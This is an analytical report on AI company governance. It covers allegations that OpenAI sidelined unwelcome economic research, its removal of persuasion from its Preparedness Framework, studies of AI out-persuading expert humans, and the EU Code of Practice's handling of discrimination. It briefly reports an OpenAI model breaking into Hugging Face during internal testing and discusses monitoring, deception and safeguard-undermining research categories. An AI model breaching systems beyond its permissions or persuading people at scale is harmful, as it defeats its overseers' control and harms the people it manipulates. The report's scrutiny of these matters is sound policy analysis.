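By December 2025 Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, according to a WIRED report relayed by Gizmodo. Lehane was nicknamed the "master of disaster" for his damage control in Bill Clinton's White House, and later worked for Airbnb and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. In April 2026 OpenAI bought TBPN, a technology talk show, for "the low hundreds of millions" of dollars. According to Fortune (2026), TBPN also reports to Lehane, although OpenAI says the show will keep its editorial independence.

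An ordinary reason to put economists in a global affairs department is that its staff deal with governments, which are a main audience for research on jobs. The drawback is that the executive who oversees the economists also has to protect the company's political position. If a study finds that AI is destroying jobs, that executive has to deal with the legislators who read it, whereas a head of research may get credit for a careful paper.

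Lehane could influence what the team publishes without rejecting a finished paper. A manager can assign staff to other work, ask for more analysis or delay a decision until the data are out of date. Researchers who want their work to appear may also learn which questions to avoid. Google's "sensitive topics" review had researchers consult its policy and public relations staff, whereas OpenAI's economists worked for Lehane, the executive in charge of public affairs. That gave him more opportunities to influence their research, but the reporting line alone doesn't show that he used them.

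### OpenAI's reply

After Cunningham left, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, responded to the concerns in an internal message that WIRED saw and eWeek quotes in part. Kwon wrote that his view of hard subjects was "not that we shouldn't talk about them". But he said OpenAI was an actor as well as a research institution and had put AI into the world, so "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes".

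The argument has some force. A university economist can predict mass unemployment and leave the response to others, but the same prediction from the company that makes the technology may lead employers to freeze hiring and students to abandon whole professions before anyone knows whether it is right. The company can also change its products or pay for retraining, so the public may reasonably expect it to do more than warn people.

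But Kwon's argument is a better reason for OpenAI to help solve a problem than for it to delay telling people about it. Governments can respond to job losses in ways that a company can't, for example by changing taxes or unemployment insurance, and they need time to do so. If OpenAI waits to disclose a problem until it has its own solution, it also decides how much time everyone else gets. In the part of his message that eWeek quotes, Kwon neither says that the company held back findings nor rules it out, but the message does show that the dispute had reached senior management.

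OpenAI spokesperson Rob Friedlander told WIRED that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji, and that the team's rigorous analysis covered both where benefits were emerging and where disruption might arise. The expansion may well be real, but a larger team can publish more papers and still release welcome results more readily than unwelcome ones. OpenAI's published work is a better test of his claim that the team covers both benefits and disruption. In late 2025 the team reported that AI saved the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day, and WIRED's sources cited this as an example of the positive findings the company preferred to promote.

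### Five projects

The Times article, by Jasmine Sun, a journalist who covers Silicon Valley, contained more specific allegations. It was mainly about the fear that automation would create a "permanent underclass". Sun says in *notes on AI, labor, and China* that she spent two and a half months on it and interviewed more than 50 people. According to Saunders in *AI Politics 13*, several people told Sun anonymously that Lehane had killed or sidelined OpenAI research on AI's environmental impact, the gender gap in ChatGPT use, the gap between urban and rural use, how ChatGPT steers users' career decisions, and long-run economic forecasting.

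Saunders, a social scientist who writes a newsletter on AI politics, notes that this was the only anonymously sourced claim in an article full of named sources. In an interview that Truex published in *Will AI Create A Permanent Underclass?*, Sun said that many people in AI want to speak about the economic risks but work at companies that restrict what they can say. One would therefore expect the sources to be anonymous if the claim were true. But some of them may also have spoken to WIRED, so the two articles may not be independent evidence.

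Lehane told Sun on the record, "We want to do applied physics, not theoretical physics." Saunders points out that Lehane didn't deny giving some kinds of research a lower priority. Sun's anonymous sources described a blunter rule, that OpenAI was "not going to release something about a problem until we have a solution". Kwon's message is similar, but he doesn't state such a rule in the part that eWeek quotes.

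Of the five projects, Lehane's comparison fits only the long-run forecasting well. That work is speculative, and even Saunders accepts that it may be premature for a technology only three years old. But measuring how many women or rural people use ChatGPT, or how much electricity it consumes, is ordinary research on the present. Lehane could still defend dropping those projects if "applied" means research that leads directly to a product or policy, but he would then be judging research by whether OpenAI can act on it.

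For each project, the table lists related work that OpenAI has published or invited, and a possible reason for dropping the project that is unrelated to the company's image. The outside programme in the middle column is the Economic Research Exchange, which OpenAI launched in June 2026.

| Project | Related work by OpenAI | Possible innocent reason |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental impact | Not among the Exchange's listed questions | Energy figures could reveal technical secrets to rivals |
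| Gender gap in use | The 2025 usage study reported a shrinking gap | The team had already covered part of the question |
| Urban-rural gap in use | The Exchange asks who is not benefiting from AI, and why | Detailed location data could threaten users' privacy |
| Career advice | The Exchange asks how AI changes students' choices about learning and careers | The study would need private conversations |
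| Long-run forecasting | The Exchange asks which occupations are likely to see job losses or growth | The evidence may be too thin |

The gender gap is the most revealing of the five because OpenAI has already published on it. The company publicised the finding that the gap was shrinking and then, according to Sun's sources, stopped or sidelined further work on the subject. Managers may have thought the question was settled, or they may have feared a less flattering answer. Knowing when the later project ended and what its early results showed would help distinguish between these explanations.

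Dropping the environmental project would fit the decline in environmental reporting that Reuel and colleagues found across the industry. Saunders explains that communities in several American states are arguing over whether to stop companies building data centres, and that they rely on utility filings and consultants' projections. Both sides could have used OpenAI's own figures, though these would not have settled the arguments.

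### Stopped or withheld

The words "killed" and "sidelined" could describe cancelling a project before it has any findings or after the researchers have seen the results. Only the second is selective publication in the strict sense, because it keeps existing findings from readers outside the company.

Saunders thinks Sun's article suggests that OpenAI produced long-run forecasts and chose not to publish them, but the claim that Lehane killed or sidelined the work could be true even if nobody had finished a forecast. Saunders also says that nobody outside OpenAI knows what any of the five studies would have found.

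Managers can bias the public record by cancelling a study before it has results, if they can guess what it would find. An executive could suspect, for example, that a study of ChatGPT's electricity use will produce unwelcome headlines. If managers stop the projects that seem likely to embarrass the company and let the others continue, readers will get too favourable a picture even if every finished study is published in full. Internal project lists and the reasons managers gave at the time would show whether this happened.

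### What OpenAI did next

In April 2026, about three weeks before Sun's article, OpenAI published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, a 13-page set of proposals. According to Saunders, they include a 32-hour working week, a public wealth fund partly funded by AI companies, and extra support for workers that would start automatically when measures of job displacement passed set levels. This counts against the simplest version of the allegation, that OpenAI refuses to discuss job losses, because the company said publicly that AI might displace enough workers to justify large changes in tax and welfare.

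The dispute, however, is about OpenAI's findings rather than these proposals. The proposed automatic support would depend on measuring how many jobs AI had displaced, and OpenAI has unusually good data on how people use AI at work. The proposals also committed OpenAI to little. When asked which legislation OpenAI supported, a spokesperson declined to give examples.

The Exchange is a more direct test because it pays outsiders to do research. OpenAI (2026) announced it on 8 June with the aim of producing "credible, independent evidence" on AI's economic effects. In its request for proposals, OpenAI (2026) lists the labour market first among its questions and asks how researchers can go beyond exposure to measure which occupations are gaining or losing work, a question that "GPTs are GPTs" left open. Other questions deal with unequal access, the concentration of economic power among firms,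 and people's dependence on AI platforms. The answers could reflect badly on OpenAI, which suggests that the company was not looking only for good news.

Each project receives a grant of $25,000 and $7,500 a month for a research assistant or contractor, so a year-long project could receive $115,000. Researchers also get access, under a non-disclosure agreement, to approved data on how people use OpenAI's products. They remain independent in how they design and analyse their studies.

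Researchers have less freedom when they publish. They must share intermediate findings with OpenAI's economists and coordinate publication through an "agreed OpenAI review path". OpenAI says this is to ensure accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". The first three are fairly easy to define, but "appropriate context" could mean anything from adding a missing caveat to adding a paragraph about AI's benefits. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI rules out cutting a finding merely because it is unfavourable, but the request for proposals contains no such promise. It also contains no rule on who has the final say if OpenAI and a researcher disagree. OpenAI describes the request's terms as preliminary, so the signed contracts may settle both points.

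A project could also meet the stated minimum without the public learning anything, because the one written output required of researchers can be a memo.

The Exchange cannot replace all five of the projects Sun described. OpenAI says it will not share conversation data "under any circumstances". This protects users, but it also prevents outsiders in the programme from examining the career advice ChatGPT has given to real people. A researcher could pose as a student and record the answers, but only OpenAI could study what millions of actual students asked and were told.

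By August, OpenAI had named 19 researchers in 14 teams, from universities including Chicago, Berkeley, Yale and Columbia. They have reputations to protect, and most could return to other work if the collaboration went badly. Young researchers may feel less free. Sun told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that a friend doing an AI doctorate at Berkeley had seen fellow students shape their dissertations to win jobs at AI companies. Those students were computer scientists, but economists could face the same temptation. OpenAI's economic research team also hosts three doctoral students as visiting researchers.

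The public list of teams lets outsiders ask later what became of each project, a little like a medical trial register. The shortest projects last two months, so the first results were not due before about October 2026. If several teams report harm to workers, that would be good evidence against the claim that OpenAI won't publish bad news. The claim would gain support if teams that looked at harm stay silent while the others publish. OpenAI offers no such list for the work of its own economists, who were the subject of the original complaint.

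### Anthropic's bad news

Anthropic is the obvious comparison because it sells similar products under the same political pressures. It publishes a regular report, the Economic Index, on how people use its chatbot, Claude. *What ChatGPT Users Want* notes that the third edition covered both consumers and businesses. Anthropic has also published findings that make its products look worse, and Saunders describes two. The first, released in January 2026, was that some users had handed their most personal decisions to Claude and later regretted it. One told the chatbot, "You made me do stupid things." The second came from an experiment with junior engineers. Those who used an AI coding assistant finished their tasks not much faster than the others and understood the work less well when researchers tested them afterwards.

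These findings are close to the subjects that OpenAI reportedly dropped. A study of people who regret following Claude's advice resembles a study of how ChatGPT influences careers. Saunders adds that Anthropic's researchers are also studying the gender gap but have not yet published results. He concludes that Anthropic publishes more findings that are embarrassing to itself than OpenAI does.

Publishing bad news may also help Anthropic's brand, and Saunders thinks it is partly a strategy. Customers may trust a chatbot company more if it admits faults. Only Anthropic gets credit for reporting the engineering result, and the result probably does the company little harm because rival coding assistants could weaken programmers' skills in the same way.

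Anthropic's warnings about jobs have more clearly hurt the company. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has repeatedly said that AI could automate large parts of white-collar work. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win regulation that would suit it. Sun told Truex that she believes the warnings are sincere, partly because they didn't make anyone like Anthropic more. She also said that both Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, softened their language about economic disruption as their companies prepared to go public. Amodei's incentives may affect how strongly he words his warnings, even if he believes them.

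A commercial motive doesn't make the two studies wrong, and other researchers can use them whatever Anthropic's reason for releasing them. But two unfavourable papers don't show how many others the company withheld, or whether it releases unfavourable findings as readily as welcome ones. Saunders used insiders' accounts to list projects that OpenAI reportedly dropped, but he has no such list for Anthropic. He does point out that the results of an internal survey of Anthropic's employees became public in April 2026 only because someone leaked them.

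## How persuasion left OpenAI's safety framework and returned in a legal document

Outsiders learned about OpenAI's dropped economic projects from anonymous insiders. Safety frameworks are easier to investigate because developers publish them and anyone can compare versions. OpenAI treated persuasion as a possible source of catastrophe in December 2023 and removed it from its framework in April 2025. In May 2026 the company listed "harmful manipulation" in a separate document, which it wrote to comply with European and Californian law.

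### Persuasion in the first framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and models that act autonomously. OpenAI promised to rate its models low, medium, high or critical in each category. If a model rated high in any of them, OpenAI could not release it until safeguards had brought the rating down to medium.

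The persuasion ratings compared a model with human persuaders. Persuading people well usually takes a lot of human effort, whereas a model can produce content as persuasive as its abilities allow at almost no cost. A low-rated model was about as persuasive as a poor article. A medium-rated model matched an op-ed from a reputable news source or a conversation with an ordinary person, and OpenAI thought it would significantly help scammers and political campaigns. A high-rated model matched a "country-wide change agent", a phrase OpenAI did not define, and could dramatically affect elections. A critical-rated model could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests, and OpenAI described it as "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states".

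OpenAI admitted that its thresholds were speculative. It presented the four categories as a minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision, and expected the list to grow.

Before OpenAI revised the framework, it had rated its recent models medium on persuasion, meaning it judged them about as persuasive as ordinary people. A rating one level higher would have blocked a release. The medium rating doesn't show how close the models were to that level, because it covers everything from the persuasiveness of a typical op-ed to just short of that of a national leader.

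### What version 2 removed

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). It also adds a list of "Research Categories" for capabilities that don't qualify for tracking but could still contribute to severe harm. OpenAI promised to develop tests for these and to publish summaries of its findings where feasible. Nuclear and radiological threats moved to this list, but persuasion is on neither.

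OpenAI's 2023 persuasion category included tests of deception and of social engineering, which means tricking people into giving away information or access. In version 2, OpenAI moved social engineering to a research category covering a model's ability to act alone for long periods, and deception to another covering its ability to undermine safeguards. It dropped the large-scale persuasion of ordinary people, including voters.

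For major releases, version 2 commits OpenAI to publishing the tests it ran in each tracked category. OpenAI said it would continue to study how persuasive its models are, but the framework no longer requires it to test persuasion before a release or publish the results.

### Which criterion does persuasion fail?

In version 2, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria. OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", without saying which criterion they failed. The table applies each criterion to persuasion.

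| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Does persuasion meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm | Probably. Propaganda could set off mass violence, for example |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for severe harm | Partly. Researchers can test whether a model changes minds, but the link to mass harm is loose |
| Severe | A plausible scenario in which thousands of people die or suffer grave injury, or damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars | Only in extreme scenarios |
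| Net new | An outcome nobody could achieve with the tools of 2021, at that scale or cost or by that kind of attacker | Probably, because models make skilled persuasion so cheap |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that nobody can feasibly prevent once it is under way | Doubtful for slow changes in opinion, more likely for a panic just before an election |

The most likely reason is severity, since the same sentence refers to OpenAI's definition of severe harm. That definition is based on deaths and financial losses, so it leaves out most political harm. A foreign government that used a chatbot to swing an election would do great damage to a democracy, but it might not kill anyone or cause a measurable financial loss.

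But the definition had not changed much. In 2023 OpenAI defined catastrophic risk as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or the severe harm or death of "many individuals". A weapon for controlling nation-states would meet both definitions. So OpenAI must have either come to think such a weapon was less plausible or decided that the more ordinary harms of persuasion didn't belong in the framework.

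OpenAI could also argue that harm from persuasion isn't irremediable, because journalists and rival campaigns can answer propaganda. It set a lower bar for AI self-improvement, which does no direct harm. It tracks this as a "potentially irremediable" risk that could have "hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences". There is a reasonable case for treating the two differently, since faster AI research could make every other risk harder to control. But OpenAI needed to explain why an indirect and unpredictable route to disaster was enough reason to track self-improvement and not persuasion.

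OpenAI introduced the criteria in the same revision that removed persuasion, so they are not an independent check on that decision. OpenAI says they were partly informed by the safety framework of Meta, a competitor. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether staff settled on the criteria first and then found that persuasion did not meet them.

An internal document may contain the answer. OpenAI (2023) required any team proposing a change to the framework to submit the new wording with the evidence for and against the change. The proposal then went to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, and on to the company's leadership. If OpenAI followed this procedure when it dropped persuasion, the team's proposal included the evidence against doing so.

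### Risks that nobody has learned to measure

The measurability criterion has a sensible purpose, because a company can't act on a threshold if it can't tell when a model has crossed it.

Under this criterion, a risk can go untracked simply because nobody has built a test for it. Suppose that two risks are equally likely to kill 10,000 people. Biologists have written an exam that shows whether a model can help with the first. The second depends on how a million people's opinions change over two years, and nobody knows how to test for that before a release. Only the first can have a threshold, so the company has a reason to keep improving the biology exam while the second risk stays unmeasured. Developers build many of the tests themselves, so their research priorities help determine which risks can qualify.

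OpenAI promises to work on tests for its research categories, so a risk that lacks good tests can be listed there while they are developed. It kept nuclear weapons as a research category, for example, even though it says that nobody can fully study the nuclear risk outside a classified setting. OpenAI had already tested and rated its models on persuasion. If its only objection had been that the tests were too weak, the research list would have been the obvious place for persuasion.

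A weakness of the persuasion tests is that they can show that a conversation changed someone's mind, but not that a thousand such conversations would change a country. Tests for biological weapons are also indirect, since they cover only the steps towards making one, but experts can say fairly confidently how a working weapon would lead to mass death. It is harder to say how a persuasive chatbot would lead to a comparable disaster, because that would depend on the choices of millions of people.

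### Usage rules and monitoring

OpenAI said it removed persuasion from the framework because other policies suit the risk better. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it would handle persuasion through its Model Spec (a public statement of how its models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It also argued that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and cited its support for state laws on labelling the origin of AI content.

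A good argument for relying on investigations is that they can show how people use a model's output. A letter urging people to stay at home on election day might be written for a novel or sent to a million voters. Testing the model before release can't show which, but an investigator who sees hundreds of accounts requesting similar letters can tell.

However, OpenAI already planned to monitor misuse under the 2023 framework, alongside its tests. Version 2 removed the tests without adding a new kind of monitoring. Monitoring also produces evidence after a model's release, too late to help OpenAI decide whether to release it.

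Monitoring also works only if the company knows which models to watch. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. The breach happened during internal testing rather than in a public product, but a company could underestimate a model's persuasiveness in the same way, especially if it no longer rated that ability.

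Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported the removal of persuasion in its headline the next day. thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risk areas, and warned that the company's own list of changes was incomplete. The list does disclose the removal of persuasion. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* expressed moderate worry about the thresholds for the remaining risks, above all cyberattacks, and pointed out that the framework contains little about the tests themselves.

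OpenAI also had a commercial reason to prefer a framework without persuasion. Businesses want software that sells products and raises money, and in 2023 OpenAI compared a model rated medium for persuasion to a large, cheap and moderately skilled workforce for marketing and politics. Persuasive writing is also hard to separate from good writing, so safeguards strong enough to bring a high rating down to medium might have made the product worse for everyone.

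Events in 2026 showed how much a tracked risk can disrupt a company's work. After the Hugging Face break-in, and early evidence that its Astra model might have critical cybersecurity capabilities, OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks and put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) on hold. OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI accepted this disruption, which is evidence that it doesn't abandon every threshold that becomes inconvenient. But it had removed the persuasion threshold before any model reached it, so it never had to choose between accepting similar disruption and dropping that threshold.

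### When a rival releases a dangerous model

Version 2 also lets OpenAI change the safeguards it requires of itself in a tracked category if another developer releases a model with high or critical capability in that category without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are stronger.

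The argument rests on marginal risk, the extra danger that one more model adds. In an invented example, the chance of a major attack is 1% a year and rises to 3% when a rival releases a dangerous model with no safeguards. If OpenAI then weakens its own safeguards, the chance rises only to 3.1%, because attackers already have the rival's model. Strict safeguards at OpenAI would burden its customers and prevent little.

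If ten developers make the same calculation and each in turn adds 0.1 percentage points, together they raise the chance of an attack from 3% to 4%, although each can fairly call its own contribution small. OpenAI's promise to stay safer than the rival offers limited protection, since a company with weak safeguards can still be safer than a competitor with none.

OpenAI would also estimate the marginal risk itself, and it would benefit from a low estimate. The clause requires it to share evidence that its safeguards are stronger than the rival's, but not its evidence that overall risk has barely changed. Another part of version 2 lets the Safety Advisory Group consider the risk from other companies' models when it decides whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI has to make a public announcement only when it adjusts the required level, so rivals' behaviour could influence a release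 decision without being announced.

The clause doesn't apply to persuasion, because the framework requires no persuasion safeguards that OpenAI could relax.

### Harmful manipulation in the 2026 document

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets its legal obligations. The framework covers four risks that the EU's code of practice requires developers to assess: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. It defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations and election interference. This is close to the persuasion risk that OpenAI stopped tracking in 2025.

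| | December 2023 | April 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that counts | Hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or severe harm or death for many people | Hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or death or grave injury for thousands | Includes over 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Status of persuasion | Tracked | Neither tracked nor a research category | Listed as harmful manipulation |
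| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | None | None |
| Effect on a release | A high rating blocks it until safeguards lower the rating | None under the framework | No threshold at which OpenAI must hold a model back |
| Reporting | A scorecard, with independent audits | No specific promise | A model report and system card, with no test named |

The document gives three tiers of capability, with examples, for each of the other three risks. It covers manipulation in a single paragraph, where OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" because manipulation is so new as a systemic risk. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three, but says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation.

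The newness of the subject is a weak excuse, because OpenAI had written four levels of persuasion, each with a definition and a rationale, two and a half years earlier. It could have revised those levels and labelled them provisional, just as it sets out tiers for loss of control while describing most of them as exploratory.

The missing tiers matter because OpenAI uses such tiers to decide whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. It promises not to release a model whose risk is too high, but it has not defined "too high" for manipulation. An outsider therefore could not show that OpenAI had broken its promise, and OpenAI's own staff would have no agreed threshold to cite if they wanted to delay a release.

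OpenAI again says that monitoring after release may be better than testing beforehand. It promises to record the results of its risk assessments in a model report and to publish details in system cards or other reports at launch. But if it runs no manipulation test before launch, it has no test result to publish, and a system card that omits manipulation would not clearly break the framework. A card could show progress by naming a test, comparing the model's results with those of people or earlier models, and stating what result would delay a release.

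In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, and that the new document applies the relevant parts of it to legal requirements. But the Preparedness Framework has no section on manipulation, so for now the new document does little more than list the risk. The listing still gives regulators something specific to ask about, and OpenAI has promised to review the document at least once a year and to publish its reasons for any important change within 30 days.

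### Evidence that models can out-persuade experts

Less than three weeks after OpenAI called its approach exploratory, researchers from UK AISI and Oxford published the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026). In their tests, AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. Donations are stronger evidence of persuasion than self-reported changes of opinion.

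These results exceed OpenAI's old description of a medium-rated model, which was only as persuasive as typical human writing or conversation. They don't establish a high rating either, because a skilled canvasser is not a country-wide change agent, and OpenAI had no level in between for experts. If the 2023 framework had still been in force, OpenAI would have had to decide how to rate such a model, and a high rating would have blocked its release until safeguards reduced the risk.

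The study also weakens the argument that persuasion is too hard to measure. It compared AI with a demanding human standard, and OpenAI could do the same before a release. The severity of the risk remains an open question. Raising money from individuals is far less severe than causing thousands of deaths, and voters in a real campaign also hear from the other side. But the results make it harder to dismiss the risk as minor without further tests.

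### The promised rewrite

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI said it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework and intended to involve outside organisations. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described this as a rewrite already in progress, prompted by models approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds. The Next Web added that in July OpenAI had dissolved the preparedness team, which had been responsible for the framework.

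The new version does not appear to have come out by mid-November. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, still linked to the April 2025 announcement when it referred to the Preparedness Framework. The posts listed on OpenAI's *Safety* news page from 7 October to 9 November include no replacement. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, described stricter isolation and monitoring of the company's models, and new "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. The three tracked categories of April 2025 therefore still seem to be in force.

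OpenAI's August plans covered monitoring, alignment and computer security, and did not mention persuasion. The company did, however, update the Model Spec, one of the places it had moved the subject to. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that models should be honest and help users make their own decisions under the October version. OpenAI acknowledged that its models do not yet fully follow that version.

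## How fundamental rights became optional in the EU's risk list

OpenAI resumed work on manipulation risk in 2026 because a European code of practice names manipulation as a risk that developers must assess. The code's first two drafts also named large-scale discrimination as one of these risks. Google and Microsoft argued for making the assessment of discrimination optional, and the drafters did so in March 2025.

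### What signing commits a developer to

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and leaves much of the detail to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signing the Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), developers that sign can follow the Code to show that they comply with the Act, with less paperwork and more legal certainty. Developers that don't sign have to demonstrate compliance by other means, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

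Thirteen outside experts wrote the Code. The European Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, chose them for their expertise and independence, including a lack of financial interests, according to the Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The experts included Yoshua Bengio, who led the International AI Safety Report, and Anka Reuel, who later led the study of developers' reports described earlier. About 1,000 people from companies, universities, governments and campaign groups took part in the discussions.

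Most of the Code's safety duties apply only to the systemic risks that a signatory identifies, so its duties depend heavily on which risks are on the list. For each one, according to the final text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the signatory must write scenarios of how the harm could happen, test the model, and estimate the harm's probability and severity. It normally also defines tiers of dangerous capability and forecasts when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far. It may release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, and outside evaluators must usually test the model too.

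### From six compulsory risks to four

Fundamental rights are the rights in the EU's Charter, such as privacy, free expression and freedom from discrimination. The table shows how the drafters treated them in each version of the Code.

| Version | Compulsory risks | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, 14 November 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Other risks might qualify, such as risks to public health |
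| Second draft, 19 December 2024 | The same, with automated AI research now part of loss of human oversight | Signatories had to consider a further list, which included privacy and child sexual abuse material |
| Third draft, 11 March 2025 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; harmful manipulation | An optional list, which now included discrimination |
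| Final text, 10 July 2025 | The same four | Signatories must review five broad types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights, and decide which are systemic |

A summary of the first draft by the law firm DLA Piper lists six risks. Signatories had to base their risk assessments on that list, according to another law firm, A&O Shearman.

Discrimination is the only risk that the drafters took off the compulsory list. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin writes that the early drafts included infringements of fundamental rights in the core definition of systemic risk. This is too broad, because privacy and child sexual abuse material were already outside the compulsory list in December 2024. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) more precisely describes the March change to these other risks as a move from "additional" to "optional". Signatories had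 to consider them under the December draft, but under the March draft they had to do so only if they could reasonably foresee the risk, and could then set it aside unless it was specific to the most advanced capabilities.

Some protection for rights stayed on the compulsory list under the risk of harmful manipulation. Its final definition covers persuasion and deception aimed at large populations or powerful decision-makers, and mentions damage to democratic processes and exploitation of people based on protected characteristics. An election campaign that used a chatbot to mislead voters of one religion could therefore fall under a compulsory risk, but a chatbot that ranked job applicants of that religion lower probably would not.

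### How a signatory identifies other risks

"Optional" describes the third draft better than the final text, which requires every signatory to look beyond the four named risks. A signatory must first list the risks its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code's examples include discrimination, loss of privacy, environmental damage and the concentration of power. The signatory then analyses each risk's nature and sources, and decides whether it is systemic.

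A risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities, it has a significant effect on the EU market, and that effect can spread at scale through the businesses that build on the model. The signatory also weighs six other features, such as how fast the harm could happen and how hard it would be to reverse.

Suppose thousands of employers use hiring software built on one company's model, and the model favours men. The effect on the market is significant, and it spreads through every product that uses the model. But older and weaker models favour men too, so the company can conclude that the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities. It then has no duty under the Code to write scenarios, run tests or estimate the harm. The four named risks don't have to meet this condition, because the drafters already decided that they were systemic.

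If the company decides that discrimination is systemic, it takes on nearly all the duties that apply to biological weapons. The main difference is that it may use another standard of acceptable risk if capability tiers don't suit the problem.

### What counts as a systemic risk

The drafters and their critics both rely on Article 3(65) of the Act, which defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

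In their statement on the final text, the drafters say that the core of the definition of systemic risk is a link to the most advanced capabilities, and that they wrote the safety chapter for only about 5 to 15 companies. On this reading, harm to fundamental rights can be systemic only if it comes from something that weaker models can't do.

Eight of the Act's negotiators rejected this reading in a March 2025 letter to the Commission. They argued that a model's capability or reach determines whether its developer has extra duties, and that a developer with those duties must assess every kind of large-scale harm named in the Act. The digital rights group CDT similarly objects in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the drafters test for advanced capabilities twice, once to select the models and again to select the risks.

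The word "specific" supports the drafters' reading, since the definition applies it to the risk and not only to the model. The critics have better support in Recital 110, part of the Act's preamble, which gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risks. Recitals help courts interpret EU law but are not binding by themselves.

The critics' best argument is that it would be odd to regulate a model for its reach and then ignore harms that are serious mainly because of that reach. The Commission can classify a model as posing systemic risk partly because of how many people and businesses use it. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek's R1, which, judging by the company's statements, falls below the Act's threshold for computing power. If the Commission classified R1 because of its popularity, and DeepSeek signed the Code as it stood in March, the company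 could still disregard the risk of bias because weaker models are biased too.

CDT also argues that some discrimination comes from advanced capabilities. It cites research in which larger models understood African-American English better but could be more prejudiced against its speakers. This is evidence for only one kind of bias, so a company could accept it and still treat most discrimination as an old problem.

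The Act's wording can't by itself explain why the drafters changed their minds, because it was the same in March as in December, when they put discrimination on the compulsory risk list. In December they also chose risks by practical criteria, including whether major international frameworks recognised a risk and whether developers could assess it. But they warned at the time that they might have left parts of the draft unchanged only because they had not yet worked on them. They may simply have studied the legal question more closely over the winter.

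The critics are more closely connected than one might assume from the number of letters and articles. Lazaro Cabrera works for CDT's European branch, Harris signed a joint letter from campaign groups, and Caroli spent ten years working for Brando Benifei, one of the negotiators who wrote to the Commission. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected lawyers would be, although people who negotiated a law are well placed to say what they intended.

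### Leaving rights to other laws and other companies

The drafters wrote that risks such as discrimination and abuse images were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", and named the EU's rules on data protection, online platforms and dominant technology companies. According to Gilbert + Tobin, the drafters also reasoned that a model's developer can't foresee every use of it, so companies that build applications should answer for violations of rights.

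This makes some sense, because the developer of a general-purpose model may not know that a bank uses it to judge loan applications. The company that sells the loan software can test it on realistic applicants because it knows how the software will be used.

But the company that sells the software can't retrain the model. CDT points out that the Act requires makers of high-risk systems to manage only the risks they can reasonably reduce through the system's design or technical information. If the bias comes from the underlying model, they may be able to do little about it. The third draft also didn't require the model's developer to tell them how it had looked for bias in the training data.

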